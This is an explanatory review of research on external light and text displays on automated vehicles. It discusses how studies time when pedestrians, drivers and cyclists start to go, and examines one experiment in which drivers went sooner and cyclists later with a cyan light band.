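# Do external displays on automated vehicles change how soon pedestrians, drivers and cyclists go?

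## What does an intention display tell people, and what else do they go by?

In an automated vehicle, software controls the steering, acceleration and braking. At levels 4 and 5 of the SAE driving automation scale, no human operator needs to be present, so there may be no driver to wave a pedestrian across, nod at a cyclist or flash the headlights at an oncoming car. An external human-machine interface (eHMI) is a proposed substitute for these signals. It is a light, text, symbol or sound on the outside of a vehicle, usually used to signal that the vehicle is about to let other road users go first.

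The term "external human–machine interface" seems to date from about 2016, according to de Winter and Dodou (2022) in *External human–machine interfaces*, a review of the arguments for and against such displays. Carmakers were then showing concept cars with LED strips, text and projections on the ground, and researchers later tried speaking cars, googly eyes and a smile. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) collected 620 publications on the subject in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*. Most of what is known about these displays concerns pedestrians, who figure in 424 of the publications, compared with 73 for drivers and 51 for cyclists.

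### Mode, intention and instruction

Displays that look alike can carry different messages. *Road Vehicles — Ergonomic aspects of external visual communication from automated vehicles* (2018), a technical report from the international standards body ISO, separates several kinds. A message about driving mode, such as "I am driving myself", indicates that software is in control. A lamp that glows whenever the automation is on would convey this, but not whether the car will stop. A message about intention, such as "I am yielding", indicates what the vehicle will do, and an eHMI that carries such a message is an intention-based display. An instruction, which ISO calls guidance, tells the other person what to do, for example "walk".

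ISO advised against displays that tell other road users what to do. Existing signals such as turn indicators and brake lamps show only the vehicle's own state or next move. Following an instruction can also be unsafe because of traffic that the vehicle does not control. ISO points to campaigns in Israel and Sweden against drivers waving pedestrians across, which followed several accidents in which drivers beckoned schoolchildren into the road without realising that other cars were speeding through the next lane. The message "I am yielding" applies to only one vehicle, so the pedestrian still has to check the other lanes.

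De Winter and Dodou criticize the advice. They note that tests have found WALK and DON'T WALK relatively unambiguous. They also argue that if the vehicle can establish that crossing is safe, an instruction does no more than a pedestrian traffic light already does.

Researchers also sort messages by whose point of view they take. Egocentric messages take the pedestrian's, as in "Walk" or "Stop", and allocentric messages take the vehicle's, as in "Driving" or "Braking" (examples from Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Are eHMIs always helpful?*). "I am yielding" is therefore allocentric. People often can't tell which point of view a short signal takes. GO on the front of a car could mean that you should go or that the car will, and participants in several experiments have mistaken one point of view for the other when shown that word, arrows or a red lamp.

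People need time to work out whether a display's sign is about them or about the car, which can affect how soon they move. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians’ Perspective*, showed animated displays to 90 people and obtained 85 valid responses. Participants needed longer to decide this with arrows, ticks and traffic-light symbols. Text scored 4.09 out of 5, arrows 2.65, and a tick and cross 2.51.

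Egocentric and allocentric displays both have drawbacks. Ye and colleagues had 45 participants cross a virtual four-lane street while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. When a vehicle in a lane the participant was not dealing with signalled that it was yielding, egocentric displays led to more misjudgements than allocentric ones, a problem similar to the schoolchildren's accident. However, participants looked at allocentric displays for longer and experienced a higher mental load with them. All the participants were between 20 and 28, and 35 of them worked or did research in transport, so people with less interest in vehicles might find the displays even harder. According to Tran and colleagues, reviews of the field nonetheless agree on allocentric messages that inform without advising, although pedestrians sometimes prefer a direct instruction.

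### The light band

Displays most often use light to convey the message. Tran and colleagues counted 163 publications on light-based designs and 153 on screens and panels. A light band is an LED strip on the vehicle, often cyan, that pulses or blinks to show that the vehicle is yielding.

Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, chose a slowly pulsing cyan band for their comparison of pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, and their reasons are typical. The band is technically simple and needs no language, so it could serve children and people who do not read the local one. It can also show that the vehicle is yielding without looking like an order or advice. They ran the band around all four sides of the vehicle, whereas most earlier designs were only on the front. Cyclists in particular may meet a car from the side or from behind, where a strip on the front bumper would be useless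 to them.

People have to learn that a wordless signal such as a pulsing strip means "yielding", and some participants in earlier studies took light-based displays for sensors. People do seem to learn quickly, within a number of encounters, though de Winter and Dodou wonder whether they would fall back on intuition under stress or time pressure. For colour, designers favour cyan because it is neutral, whereas red and green already have traffic meanings. But some shades of cyan look green, so a pedestrian may mistake a message about the car for permission to walk.

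### What the vehicle's motion gives away

Even without a display, people can judge what a vehicle will do from kinematic cues, which are its speed, distance, braking and stopping. ISO's later guidance, *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* (2025), treats motion as implicit communication, meaning behaviour that can inform others but can also serve another purpose, such as travel. Explicit communication, such as a wave or an eHMI, serves only to inform. Motion is the more reliable cue because a car has to brake to stop, while a light can come on whatever the car is doing. ISO's 2018 report accordingly calls vehicle motion the most certain means of communication a driver has. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 73 of the 85 respondents said that the vehicle's speed mattered considerably to their decision to cross.

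Hardly anyone needs help to interpret a car that is close and holding its speed. A car that has begun to slow is harder to interpret. Colley and colleagues point out that deceleration can signal yielding, a cautious approach or uncertainty. The car may be braking for the person at the kerb, for a queue ahead, or because its software has not yet predicted what that person will do. For the first second or two, these can look identical from the pavement.

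An online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues (2022), which de Winter and Dodou summarise, helps show when pedestrians are unsure whether to cross. Participants held down a key for as long as they thought it safe to cross in front of an approaching car, while the experimenters varied when the driver made eye contact. Eye contact made no difference when the car was still far away, and it did not make people willing to cross in front of a car that was pulling away. When the car was slowing down or waiting, it made them markedly more willing to cross. If an eHMI can replace a driver's eye contact, its effect should appear in these last two situations.

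Automation may extend that stretch, because people have spent years learning how human drivers brake, and automated vehicles may brake differently. ISO's 2025 guidance warns that manufacturers may standardise how their vehicles decelerate and stop, and that a braking pattern that works well in one region could confuse people in another.

A display does not remove every ambiguity. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) examines a light display that stays solid when the vehicle is yielding to a pedestrian and sweeps from side to side when it is not. The display has no separate signal for slowing down for another reason, so a pedestrian who sees the car brake while the light is sweeping has to infer that it is braking for something else.

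### Does anyone need the display?

Some sceptics doubt that automated vehicles need displays to replace signals from a driver, because people rarely signal to each other in traffic today. Pedestrians often cannot see the driver because of darkness, glare or sunglasses, and they cross anyway. Moore and colleagues (2019), cited by de Winter and Dodou, found that pedestrians hardly changed how they walked even when the driver's seat was empty. The sceptics therefore think engineers should work on how the vehicle moves instead of adding lamps. Toyota's safety research centre has made the milder point that vehicle movement can itself communicate, which could reduce unnecessary hardware.

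Sceptics also doubt that the field can agree on a design. A survey had counted 70 concepts by mid-2019. Most experiments involve only one pedestrian and one car, so they don't show whom a signal addresses when several people are waiting.

The most worrying evidence concerns overreliance on the display. In a virtual-reality experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, participants repeatedly met automated vehicles with an LED strip that lit up when the vehicle was going to stop. At the 19th encounter, the strip lit up but the vehicle kept going. Many participants stepped into the road, and some collided with the virtual car. The researchers argued that the same could happen outside the laboratory, for instance if a vehicle signals that it is stopping for one pedestrian but fails to detect another who is nearer.

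Supporters answer that an automated vehicle plans its stop before it brakes, so a display could show people the plan before they can see the vehicle slow down, which no driver does. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance". They rely on a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues (2019), whose participants held a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Compared with having no display, participants felt safer in front of cars that stopped, and less safe in front of cars that did not, with each of the four displays tested. Of the 28 participants, 23 ranked having no display as the worst option. However, liking a display is weak evidence that it helps, and participants only had to hold a button, which is much easier than stepping off a kerb.

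The other main argument for displays is that people also misread vehicles' motion. A European analysis looked at 56 intersection crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged what would happen. Some wrongly assumed that the driver had seen them and would adjust. An early, reliable signal might have helped in such cases, though one that people misread could equally have made things worse.

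The two camps are partly describing different encounters, so both can be right. Drivers and pedestrians seldom signal to each other in traffic as a whole, where most encounters are unambiguous. The case for displays rests on the minority of encounters in which a car has slowed and nobody is sure why. Tran and colleagues reach a similar position and would ask when, for whom and in which form eHMIs are necessary, rather than whether they are. They note that turn signals and brake lights also began as optional additions to hand signals.

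### Sooner or later

If the doubt lies in the slowing phase, a display could change how soon people go in either direction.

An intention display is usually expected to let pedestrians start crossing sooner. A pedestrian at the kerb may otherwise wait until a braking car is so slow that it can only be stopping. If a light on the car pulses to show that it is stopping, she can watch less of the braking before she goes. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reviews studies in which eHMIs reduced ambiguity, particularly where the vehicle was slow or its intent was hard to perceive, and others in which pedestrians began to cross sooner. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment with a display based on eye contact in which the time people took to decide fell by about an eighth, from 2.32 to 2.03 seconds.

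But the display could also delay a pedestrian, because she has to notice it, look at it and work out what it means, and a careful person will then check it against what the car is doing. Familiarity could add to the delay, because someone who has learned that these cars light up when they yield may wait for the light even when a car has plainly slowed, where before she would have gone. The longer gazes and higher mental load that Ye and colleagues recorded fit this expectation of delay, although a longer look does not have to mean a later start, since people can look while they walk.

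Both effects can occur in the same crossing, and timing it shows only their net effect. That net effect may differ between a driver waiting to turn and a cyclist already rolling towards a junction. An average difference of zero could mean that people ignored the display, or that some left earlier because of it while others stood and watched it.

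## What exactly is timed, and when does the clock start?

A crossing time needs a starting point and an end point, and studies differ on both. The end point is whatever the researchers count as going, which ranges from walking into a virtual street to pressing a key at home. The clock may start when the scene begins, when the display lights up, when the car brakes or when the car stops. Two studies may therefore have measured different intervals even if both found that a display saved a second.

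### What counts as going

Position logging comes closest to a real crossing. Participants walk, ride or drive through a virtual scene while software records where they are. Researchers divide the scene into zones, and the entry time is the moment a participant crosses from the zone before the street or junction into the next. Colley and colleagues, for example, logged positions 50 times a second, in effect from the start of the scene.

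The log is precise to a fiftieth of a second, but people don't decide to cross at so precise a moment. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), which reviews how people cross, describes an appraising phase in which pedestrians slow down, pause or stop to judge the traffic before committing to cross. Someone who decides while still walking towards the kerb and someone who decides after standing there for three seconds may enter the street at the same moment. The recorded time also depends on where the boundary is. If it lies a metre in front of where people wait, walking to it adds most of a second.

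A simpler method is to have people step off a mock kerb. In *Efficient Paradigm to Measure Street-Crossing Onset Time of Pedestrians in Video-Based Interactions*, Faas, Mattes and colleagues (2020) had participants step onto a marked "sidewalk" in front of a screen. This started a three-second countdown, then a video of a car that approached at constant speed for three seconds before yielding. Participants stepped off when they would have crossed. The researchers subtracted the first six seconds, so "crossing onset time" was measured from when the car began to yield. Some cars did not yield, and anyone who stepped out too early in front of one saw a warning and a video of the car driving past, which gave participants a reason not to step every time.

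Timing a single step measures a real movement and needs little space, but it can't show whether the person would have hesitated or turned back halfway across. Kaß, Schoch and colleagues (2020), in *Standardized Test Procedure for External Human–Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, list the single step and the button press among the simplified measures that limit how far results apply to real traffic.

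Researchers get a continuous record when participants hold a button for as long as they feel safe to cross. A participant may hold it while the car is far away, let go as it comes closer and press again once it is clearly stopping, which a single entry time would miss. However, she can also keep holding it during seconds that she would have spent in the middle of the road. Researchers can summarise the record as the share of the approach during which people held the button. A higher share does not necessarily mean an earlier start, because the share rises both when people press sooner and when fewer of them let go in between.

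Online studies use the same idea, with participants pressing a key while they watch video. *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (Onkhar et al., 2022) recruited its participants through crowdsourcing, which makes large samples affordable. But viewers at home judge speed and distance from a flat picture, cannot look around for other traffic and do not move.

Some researchers instead ask people to press a button as soon as they recognise what the car is going to do. In *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behavior*, Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler (2020) show how much recognising can differ from going. In virtual reality, 37 participants pressed the button in one part of the study and walked in the other. When a car yielded in an ambiguous way, 11 of them misread it in the button task, compared with one in the walking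 task. People may press the button on a hunch that they would not trust enough to walk. In tests with a real car and a hidden driver, participants correctly recognised clear yielding in all 62 trials, but said in 30 of them that they would not cross.

A continuous slider records degrees of willingness. Walker, Dey and colleagues (2019), in *Feeling-of-safety slider*, built a hand-held one for use beside real roads. In a first field study, 71% of participants said they could use it naturally. Scores from the other 29% may partly reflect trouble with the device.

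Tian, Luo and Tan (2025), in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, used a tablet for the same purpose. Their 23 participants watched videos of a braking car and swiped up or down as their willingness to cross rose or fell. The researchers compared the scores second by second, from seven seconds before the car stopped to one second after. A text display reading "please cross" began to raise willingness about three seconds before the car stopped if it braked gently at first, and about two seconds before if it braked hard throughout. A single crossing time could not show when a display begins to have an effect. However, nobody knows how high a person's slider score has to be before she would actually go.

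### Waiting, crossing and the whole trip

Entry time covers only the period before the person enters the street. Time on the road runs from entry until the person reaches the other side. Total duration covers the whole scene, including any walking, riding or driving after the crossing. If a pedestrian waits two seconds longer and then crosses two seconds faster, her total duration stays the same even though both her waiting time and her crossing time have changed.

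*Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) tested several displays on automated trucks in virtual reality. With a display the study calls "environment-aware", pedestrians waited longer before the first lane and watched the nearer vehicle for longer, but then crossed that lane faster. The display would therefore seem to slow people down if only the wait were timed, and to speed them up if only the crossing were timed. With a projected display, pedestrians looked at the nearer vehicle for less time and took longer to cross the second lane. The study lists no effect of this display on waiting, so measuring only entry time would have missed these effects.

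None of these times measures safety. Ye and colleagues measured safety with post-encroachment time, the interval between the pedestrian leaving the area where a collision could happen and the vehicle reaching it. If the pedestrian leaves at 15 seconds and the vehicle arrives at 16, the post-encroachment time is one second. A display that makes people go sooner could lengthen this interval, or could shorten it if it leads them to step out in front of a car that is still moving.

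### One pedestrian, four clocks

In an invented example, a pedestrian named Ana meets the same car twice. The first time, the car has no display. It starts to brake 10 seconds into the scene and stops at 14 seconds, and Ana enters the street at 13.5 seconds. The second time, a light band on the car begins to pulse at 9 seconds, one second before the car starts to brake. The car brakes and stops at the same times as before, but Ana enters the street at 12.5 seconds.

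| Clock starts at | Without display | With display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of scene (0 s) | 13.5 s | 12.5 s | 1 s sooner |
| Signal onset (9 s) | no signal | 3.5 s | undefined |
| First braking (10 s) | 3.5 s | 2.5 s | 1 s sooner |
| Standstill (14 s) | −0.5 s | −1.5 s | 1 s sooner |

Ana's second crossing, with the display, is timed at 12.5, 3.5, 2.5 or −1.5 seconds, depending on the clock. On three of the clocks the benefit is one second, because moving the starting point by the same amount in both encounters doesn't change the difference between them. The fourth clock starts at the signal, and a car without a display has no signal. If a researcher counts from the signal when there is one and from the braking when there isn't, Ana's time is 3.5 seconds in both encounters and the measured benefit is zero. The researcher can avoid this by counting from 9 seconds in both encounters,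 when the signal came on or would have come on. That gives 4.5 seconds without the display and 3.5 with it. In the experiment by Faas and colleagues, the intention light came on as the car began to brake, so the start of braking could be used as the starting point in every condition.

Traffic can also hide a display's benefit. Suppose slower cars delay the car with the display, so that it signals, brakes and stops a second later, and Ana enters at 13.5 seconds. She is no quicker than she was without the display if the clock starts with the scene, but she is still a second quicker if it starts when the car first brakes.

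The choice of when to start the clock can also make a display seem to help when it had no effect. Suppose the car with the display brakes more gently and stops at 16 seconds instead of 14, while Ana ignores the light and enters at 13.5 seconds, as she did the first time. Measured from when the car stops, her time drops from −0.5 to −2.5 seconds, an apparent gain of two seconds that comes entirely from the car stopping later.

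### Drivers and cyclists arrive already moving

A pedestrian in an experiment usually starts at or near the kerb, so most of her entry time is waiting. Drivers and cyclists usually start some way back, so their entry time includes the trip to the junction. A cyclist who rides 60 metres at 5 metres per second arrives after 12 seconds, and one who rides at 4 metres per second arrives after 15, even if neither hesitates. A cyclist who slowed to an average of 4 metres per second to study a display would also take 15 seconds, so you can't tell from entry time alone whether a cyclist hesitated or just rode slowly.

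If a driver stops at the junction, researchers can measure the wait separately, but a cyclist may decide while rolling, so there may be no moment at which travel ends and deciding begins. Researchers can reduce the problem by starting the clock at a line shortly before the junction, or by subtracting the time the same person takes when no other traffic is present. Kaß and colleagues suggest looking at speed as well. If a display helps people see that a car will yield, they should slow down less on the approach. Trip lengths also differ, which makes it meaningless to compare a cyclist's time with a pedestrian's, and Colley and colleagues tested times only within each role.

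### People who go early, late or never

A pedestrian facing a stream of traffic may cross through a gap before the yielding car arrives. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) studied this choice with 36 participants, who delivered pizzas in a virtual city and could either jaywalk through a gap or wait until they could cross safely and legally. In a test of a display, a pedestrian who takes the earlier gap leaves before the display shows any signal. Her time then doesn't measure a response to the signal, but it is still included in the average if timing began when the scene did.

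A person who goes before the clock starts gets a negative time. Negative times are normal when researchers count from standstill, because many people go while the car is still rolling. When researchers count from first braking or signal onset, a person with a negative time can't have been reacting to that event. Neither can someone who goes a tenth of a second after it, since nobody reacts that fast.

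Other participants have no crossing time to record, because the car drives off or the trial ends before they cross. Deleting these trials can reverse a result. For example, ten people might each have 12 seconds to cross. Without a display, six of them go after 5 seconds and four never go. With the display, the same six go after 5 seconds, three of the other four go after 8, and one never goes. The average among those who crossed rises from 5 to 6 seconds, so the display seems to delay people, even though three more people crossed and nobody became slower.

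Giving everyone who stayed put a time of 12 seconds would correct the direction of the effect, with averages of 7.8 seconds without the display and 6.6 with it. But the size of the benefit would then depend on the time limit the experimenter chose. With a limit of 20 seconds, the same behaviour would produce a gain of 3.6 seconds instead of 1.2.

Extremely long times raise a similar problem. Faas and colleagues excluded values more than three times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the data) above the upper quartile or below the lower one. If the quartiles were 2 and 4 seconds, this rule would remove anything above 10 seconds. The rule removed only two values, both from one participant, so it can hardly have changed the averages. In a larger set, though, the slowest people may be those the display confused, and removing them would then make the display look better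 than it is.

### Keeping "had not crossed yet"

Survival analysis avoids the deletions because it does not need a crossing time for everyone. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. If someone is still at the kerb after 12 seconds, the analysis includes her as not having crossed by then, and statisticians call her time censored.

Analysis usually starts with the survival function S(t), which here is the share of people who have not crossed by time t. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates it in steps. Each time somebody goes, the researcher multiplies the current share by 1 − d/n, where n is the number still waiting just before that moment and d is the number who go then. In the invented experiment, six of the ten people in each condition go at 5 seconds, which leaves a share of 0.4. With the display, three of the remaining four go at 8 seconds, which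 reduces the share to 0.4 × (1 − 3/4) = 0.1. Without it, the share stays at 0.4. The two conditions therefore differ greatly, but only among the people who hesitated.

The method can also handle trials that end too soon. Suppose a headset in the display condition fails at 6 seconds for one of the three people who would have gone at 8. She is counted as waiting until 6 seconds and then drops out of the calculation. Two of the remaining three people go at 8 seconds. The estimate becomes 0.4 × (1 − 2/3), or about 0.13, which is close to the true value.

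This works only if the interruption has nothing to do with how willing the person was to cross. A failed headset probably meets that condition, but a car that drives away because the person hesitated does not. People who take an earlier gap also need separate treatment. One solution is to start everyone's clock when the scene begins and count each person as having no signal until the light comes on. The researcher then compares how likely people still waiting are to go in the next moment, with and without a signal.

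### Why the studies don't add up to one number

For their review of 620 publications, Tran and colleagues judged it infeasible to do a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Studies measured different things under the same label, their settings ranged from virtual reality to real roads, and many left out effect sizes or relied on qualitative findings. The reviewers feared that averaging such results would introduce bias, so they compared the conclusions of earlier reviews instead.

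Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the times, the usual way to put different measures on one scale, would not solve the problem. Suppose a display makes people go one second sooner. If times measured from first braking have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the standardised effect is 0.5. If times measured from the start of the scene have a standard deviation of 6 seconds, because they include travel and the wait for the car to arrive, the standardised effect is only 0.17.

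The test setting alone may change the times. Fuest and colleagues showed people the same clear yielding manoeuvre in four settings and recorded when they recognised it. This took 4.1 seconds with a real car and a hidden driver, 4.5 in virtual reality, 5.3 on video of the real car and 5.6 on video of the virtual one. The gap of 1.5 seconds is larger than many of the display effects that researchers hope to find. Part of it may come from differences between the participants, whose average age was 41 in the hidden-driver group and 27 in the virtual-reality group. Fuest and colleagues concluded that results from different settings are comparable only to a limited extent.

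### Proposals for a standard test

Kaß and colleagues propose the most detailed remedy. Their test uses a simulated track without right-of-way rules, so that only the car's behaviour and its display can determine who goes first. Participants first see the display in a learning period, and the test then compares encounters with and without it. "Time to cross" runs from when a participant first sees the automated vehicle until the participant passes the point where their paths meet. To count as efficient, a display must significantly shorten this time and also lower both mental workload and the share of time people spend looking at the vehicle.

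Passing requires more than speed. In each situation, the screen goes blank before the car's motion shows what it will do, and at least 85% of participants must correctly say what the car will do next. When the car does not yield, all 20 participants must stay at least a metre away from it.

However, the proposed clock can give a display a worse score because it is easy to see. If a bright display makes a pedestrian notice the car one second earlier, but she crosses at the same moment as before, her measured time to cross is one second longer. The clock also stops only once she is in the roadway, so the measured time includes walking as well as deciding.

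Six years later, Tran and colleagues still found the field's measures too different to combine. Other proposals do not settle the timing question. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* uses 223 questions in seven categories, including cost, accessibility and readability, to produce a score rather than a crossing time. The evaluation clause in ISO's 2025 design guidance takes up at most about one of its 58 pages. The British standards body BSI lists a separate ISO project under *Road Vehicles*, ISO/TR 23720, on methods for evaluating how other road users behave when automated vehicles communicate with them.

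## Does one display speed up pedestrians, drivers and cyclists alike?

Colley and colleagues tested one display on pedestrians, drivers and cyclists. With the display, drivers entered a junction sooner and cyclists entered one later, but the researchers detected no effect on pedestrians. They describe the experiment as the first to compare one display across all three groups. Most timing studies put people in only one role, usually the pedestrian's. The researchers wanted to find out whether an automated vehicle needs a separate signal for each group, because several signals on one car could confuse everybody, particularly since people may walk, cycle and drive within a single trip.

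### Forty people, eighteen runs each

Forty people aged 21 to 30 took part, 30 of them students. All had a driving licence, but the researchers did not screen for cycling experience. The design was within-subjects, so each person completed 18 runs, covering three roles, with and without the display, at three levels of distraction. The first level had only basic traffic. The second added visual noise, meaning people standing nearby, out of the participant's path. The third added interference, meaning cyclists or pedestrians whose paths crossed the participant's. A session took about 75 minutes, including a questionnaire after every run.

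Participants wore the same virtual-reality headset in all three roles, which also tracked their gaze. As pedestrians, they walked in a space of about 7 by 2 metres. As drivers, they used a gaming steering wheel and pedals. As cyclists, they pedalled a real bicycle with a speed sensor on its rear wheel, while a fan simulated wind.

The display was the all-round cyan light band, mounted on a white car. A separate light around the rear-view mirror marked the car as automated. In every run, an automated car gave way to the participant, so the experiment can't show whether the band also helps people hold back when a car isn't going to stop for them.

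### Three streets

The pedestrian stands on the pavement and wants to cross a two-lane road. Automated and human-driven cars pass in equal numbers in the near lane, while only human-driven cars use the far lane. After 18 seconds, the next automated car stops, but the cars in the far lane do not, so the pedestrian still has to find a gap there.

The participant drives up to a four-way junction without signs or traffic lights and wants to turn left. A human-driven car on the right and an automated car opposite are also signalling left. The scene comes from an earlier experiment, *Investigating the Effects of External Communication and Automation Behavior on Manual Drivers* (Colley, Fabian and Rukzio, 2022), which calls it a deadlock. Under German rules, traffic from the right goes first, and anyone turning left must let oncoming traffic through. The participant therefore waits for the car on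 the right, that car waits for the automated car on its own right, and the automated car waits for the oncoming participant.

German law may settle who goes first. Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), Germany's road traffic regulations, two oncoming vehicles that are both turning left must normally turn in front of each other. The automated car would then not have to wait for the participant and could go first, followed by the car on the right and finally the participant. Few drivers would work this out at the wheel, so the junction can still feel like a deadlock. But on this reading, the automated car gives up its own turn when it yields. The regulations allow people to rely on another road user giving up a turn only once they have reached an understanding with whoever is giving it up, and here the light band has to replace a driver's nod or wave.

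The light band also leaves some doubt, because the car on the right has priority over the participant too and has no display. The participant has to assume that this car will keep waiting for the automated car.

The cyclist rides straight ahead on a cycle path beside the road, towards a junction with a side street. Automated cars in the neighbouring lane are turning right into that street, across the cyclist's path. German law requires turning vehicles to give way to bicycles travelling in the same direction. A car that turns anyway may hit the cyclist, a crash known as a right hook.

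### Drivers sooner, cyclists later

For both entry time and total duration, the clock starts with the scene.

| Role | Entry time without display | Entry time with display | Total duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15.05 s | 13.79 s | 22.74 s without, 21.36 s with |
| Cyclists | 18.84 s | 20.24 s | 26.57 s overall, no significant effect |
| Pedestrians | no significant effect | no significant effect | 28.29 s overall, no significant effect |

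With the display, drivers entered the junction 1.26 seconds sooner than without it (F(1,39) = 8.20, p = .007), while cyclists entered theirs 1.40 seconds later (F(1,39) = 4.97, p = .032). Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the display had no effect. The times were not normally distributed, so the researchers adjusted and ranked them with the aligned rank transform (ART) before running an analysis of variance.

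The display saved drivers time almost entirely before they entered the junction, by shortening the approach and the wait. The turn itself, calculated as total duration minus entry time, took 7.69 seconds without the display and 7.57 seconds with it.

The standard deviation of cyclists' entry times also rose, from 5.06 seconds without the display to 6.51 with it, whereas the drivers' hardly changed. A delay of 1.4 seconds on every run would not have changed the spread, so the display probably delayed some riders a good deal and others little or not at all. Cyclists' total duration did not change significantly. They may have made up the lost time after the junction, but total duration varies a lot, which could also have hidden a difference of a second or so.

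### Everyone liked it better

The questionnaires show none of this disagreement between roles. Averaged over all three, every rating improved with the display.

| Rating | Scale | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 1 to 20, lower is easier | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Perceived safety | −3 to +3 | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust | 1 to 5 | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understandability | 1 to 5 | 3.11 | 3.93 |

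Participants also found cars with the display more useful and more satisfying to deal with. On a standard usability scale, every scene with the display scored above the average of 68, and most scenes without it scored below.

The researchers also looked for interaction effects, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, and found one only for usability ratings. They found no sign that the display improved ratings of safety, trust or mental demand more for one role than another. Cyclists felt less safe than drivers and pedestrians, and trusted the cars less than pedestrians did. The display seems to have reassured cyclists too, even though they then took longer to enter the junction.

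Colley and colleagues conclude that different road users don't need different displays, and that one design could become a standard. Their ratings support this, but their entry times don't if a display is meant to get people moving sooner. A delay isn't always bad, because a cyclist who waits until a turning car has plainly stopped loses a second but no longer has to guess what it will do. The researchers did not report how close cars and bicycles came, so the results don't show whether the delay made cyclists safer.

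The ratings may also differ less between roles than the display's real benefits do. Before each run, participants were told in writing whether the automated vehicles would communicate through an additional display. Participants who had just read that there would be a display may have expected an easier run and rated it accordingly. That expectation would raise the scores in all three roles, even if the band was much more useful in one of them.

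### When did the band blink?

Colley and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the band came on before the car had stopped. In their description of the design, the band blinks when the car intends to yield, but in a picture caption, it blinks when the car fully stops.

The second answer seems more likely. In their discussion, the researchers report complaints that a signal which came on only at a full stop was late, and they recommend signalling during the approach instead. One participant said that cars with the display "always showed their intentions very late". If the band did come on only at standstill, it was dark while the car was braking, even though the researchers had chosen yielding scenes because a braking car is hard to interpret. In that case, they tested the effect of a stationary car confirming that it is waiting, and a band that lit up earlier might have had quite different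 effects.

They are also inconsistent about what participants knew. They say they did not explain what the LED strip meant, because they wanted to see whether people would understand it intuitively. But in the text for runs with the display, printed in an appendix, they told participants that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. Participants reread the texts before every run, so each would have read this explanation nine times. The experiment therefore can't show whether someone new to the display would know what it meant. Even so, some participants seem to have found it unclear. One said they had to learn at first what the vehicle wanted to tell them, and another thought the blinking might need an explanation.

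Together, these two problems could have misled participants. Someone who believed the text would expect the band on a yielding car to start blinking straight away. If the band stayed dark until the car had stopped, that participant could have thought a braking car with a dark band was not going to yield.

Colley and colleagues write in their discussion that the display did not reduce total duration, but drivers' total duration fell significantly, by 1.38 seconds. Their abstract lists the improved ratings but omits the display's effects on timing, including the finding that cyclists entered later.

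The researchers also describe the order of the runs as both fully counterbalanced and a Latin square. Full counterbalancing uses every possible order equally often. That is feasible for three roles, which have six orders, but not for 18 conditions, which have more than six quadrillion. A Latin square only ensures that each condition appears once in every position. The order could matter because, as the researchers acknowledge, participants soon learned where the automated cars always stopped. A check for learning and fatigue found no significant effect of trial number, although the graphs published with it show only the ratings, not the entry times.

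### Why did cyclists go later?

Colley and colleagues do not explain the cyclists' delay, but their recordings could test several possible reasons for it.

Cyclists may have spent the extra time looking at the car. With the display, automated cars took up a larger share of their gaze in two of the three scenes, the one without distraction and the one with interference. Drivers and pedestrians divided their gaze in much the same way with and without it. Ye and colleagues found that pedestrians also looked for a long time at displays that take the vehicle's point of view. But Colley and colleagues did not test the gaze shares statistically. Cyclists may also have looked at the car more because they had already stopped beside it and had more time to look.

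The researchers logged gaze and position together, so they could separate these possibilities by counting only the looks that came before a rider began to slow down, then checking whether the riders who looked longest also entered latest. The scene with visual noise provides a second test. Cyclists did not look at the cars more there, so if looking caused the delay, the delay should have been smaller in that scene. The researchers report no significant interaction between display and distraction for cyclists' entry times. This counts slightly against looking as the cause, although such a difference would be hard to detect with forty people.

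If cyclists did look for longer, that does not necessarily mean they were confused. Across all three roles, people who looked at the automated vehicle for longer reported slightly lower mental demand (a correlation of −0.11, or about 1% of the variation). Looking time had no detectable relationship with how well people said they understood the vehicle.

The simulator's brakes may also have affected the result. Participants complained that the bicycle braked too slowly, and the researchers think this made cyclists feel less secure. The brakes were the same with and without the display, so they can't explain a difference between the two on their own, but they could have made one larger. If a blinking car made riders want to stop as a precaution, slow brakes would have forced them to start braking early.

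The position log could also be used to test this, because it would show whether riders stopped or just rode more slowly. Riders would arrive 1.4 seconds later if they all rode about 7% more slowly. The average would be the same if several riders stopped and the rest rode normally, and that would fit the wider spread better.

The third possibility is that cyclists waited for the signal. Without the display, a cyclist who has priority by law and sees the car slowing may keep riding. With the display, she has just read that the car will blink as soon as it intends to let her cross, which suggests that she needs its permission despite her priority. An unlit band then gives her a reason to hold back, and if it lights up only once the car has stopped, she may wait until then.

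The idea that cyclists waited for the signal fits more of the evidence than the other two explanations. It is consistent with the text that participants read and their complaints about late signals. It would also explain the wider spread of times, since some riders would wait for the light and others would rely on the car's braking. It is still only a guess. If it is right, few cyclists should have entered the junction before the band came on, and many should have entered soon afterwards. Checking this requires knowing when the band came on in each run. The researchers do not list that time among their logged data, but it may be possible to reconstruct it from the simulation, since the cars kept stopping at the same points.

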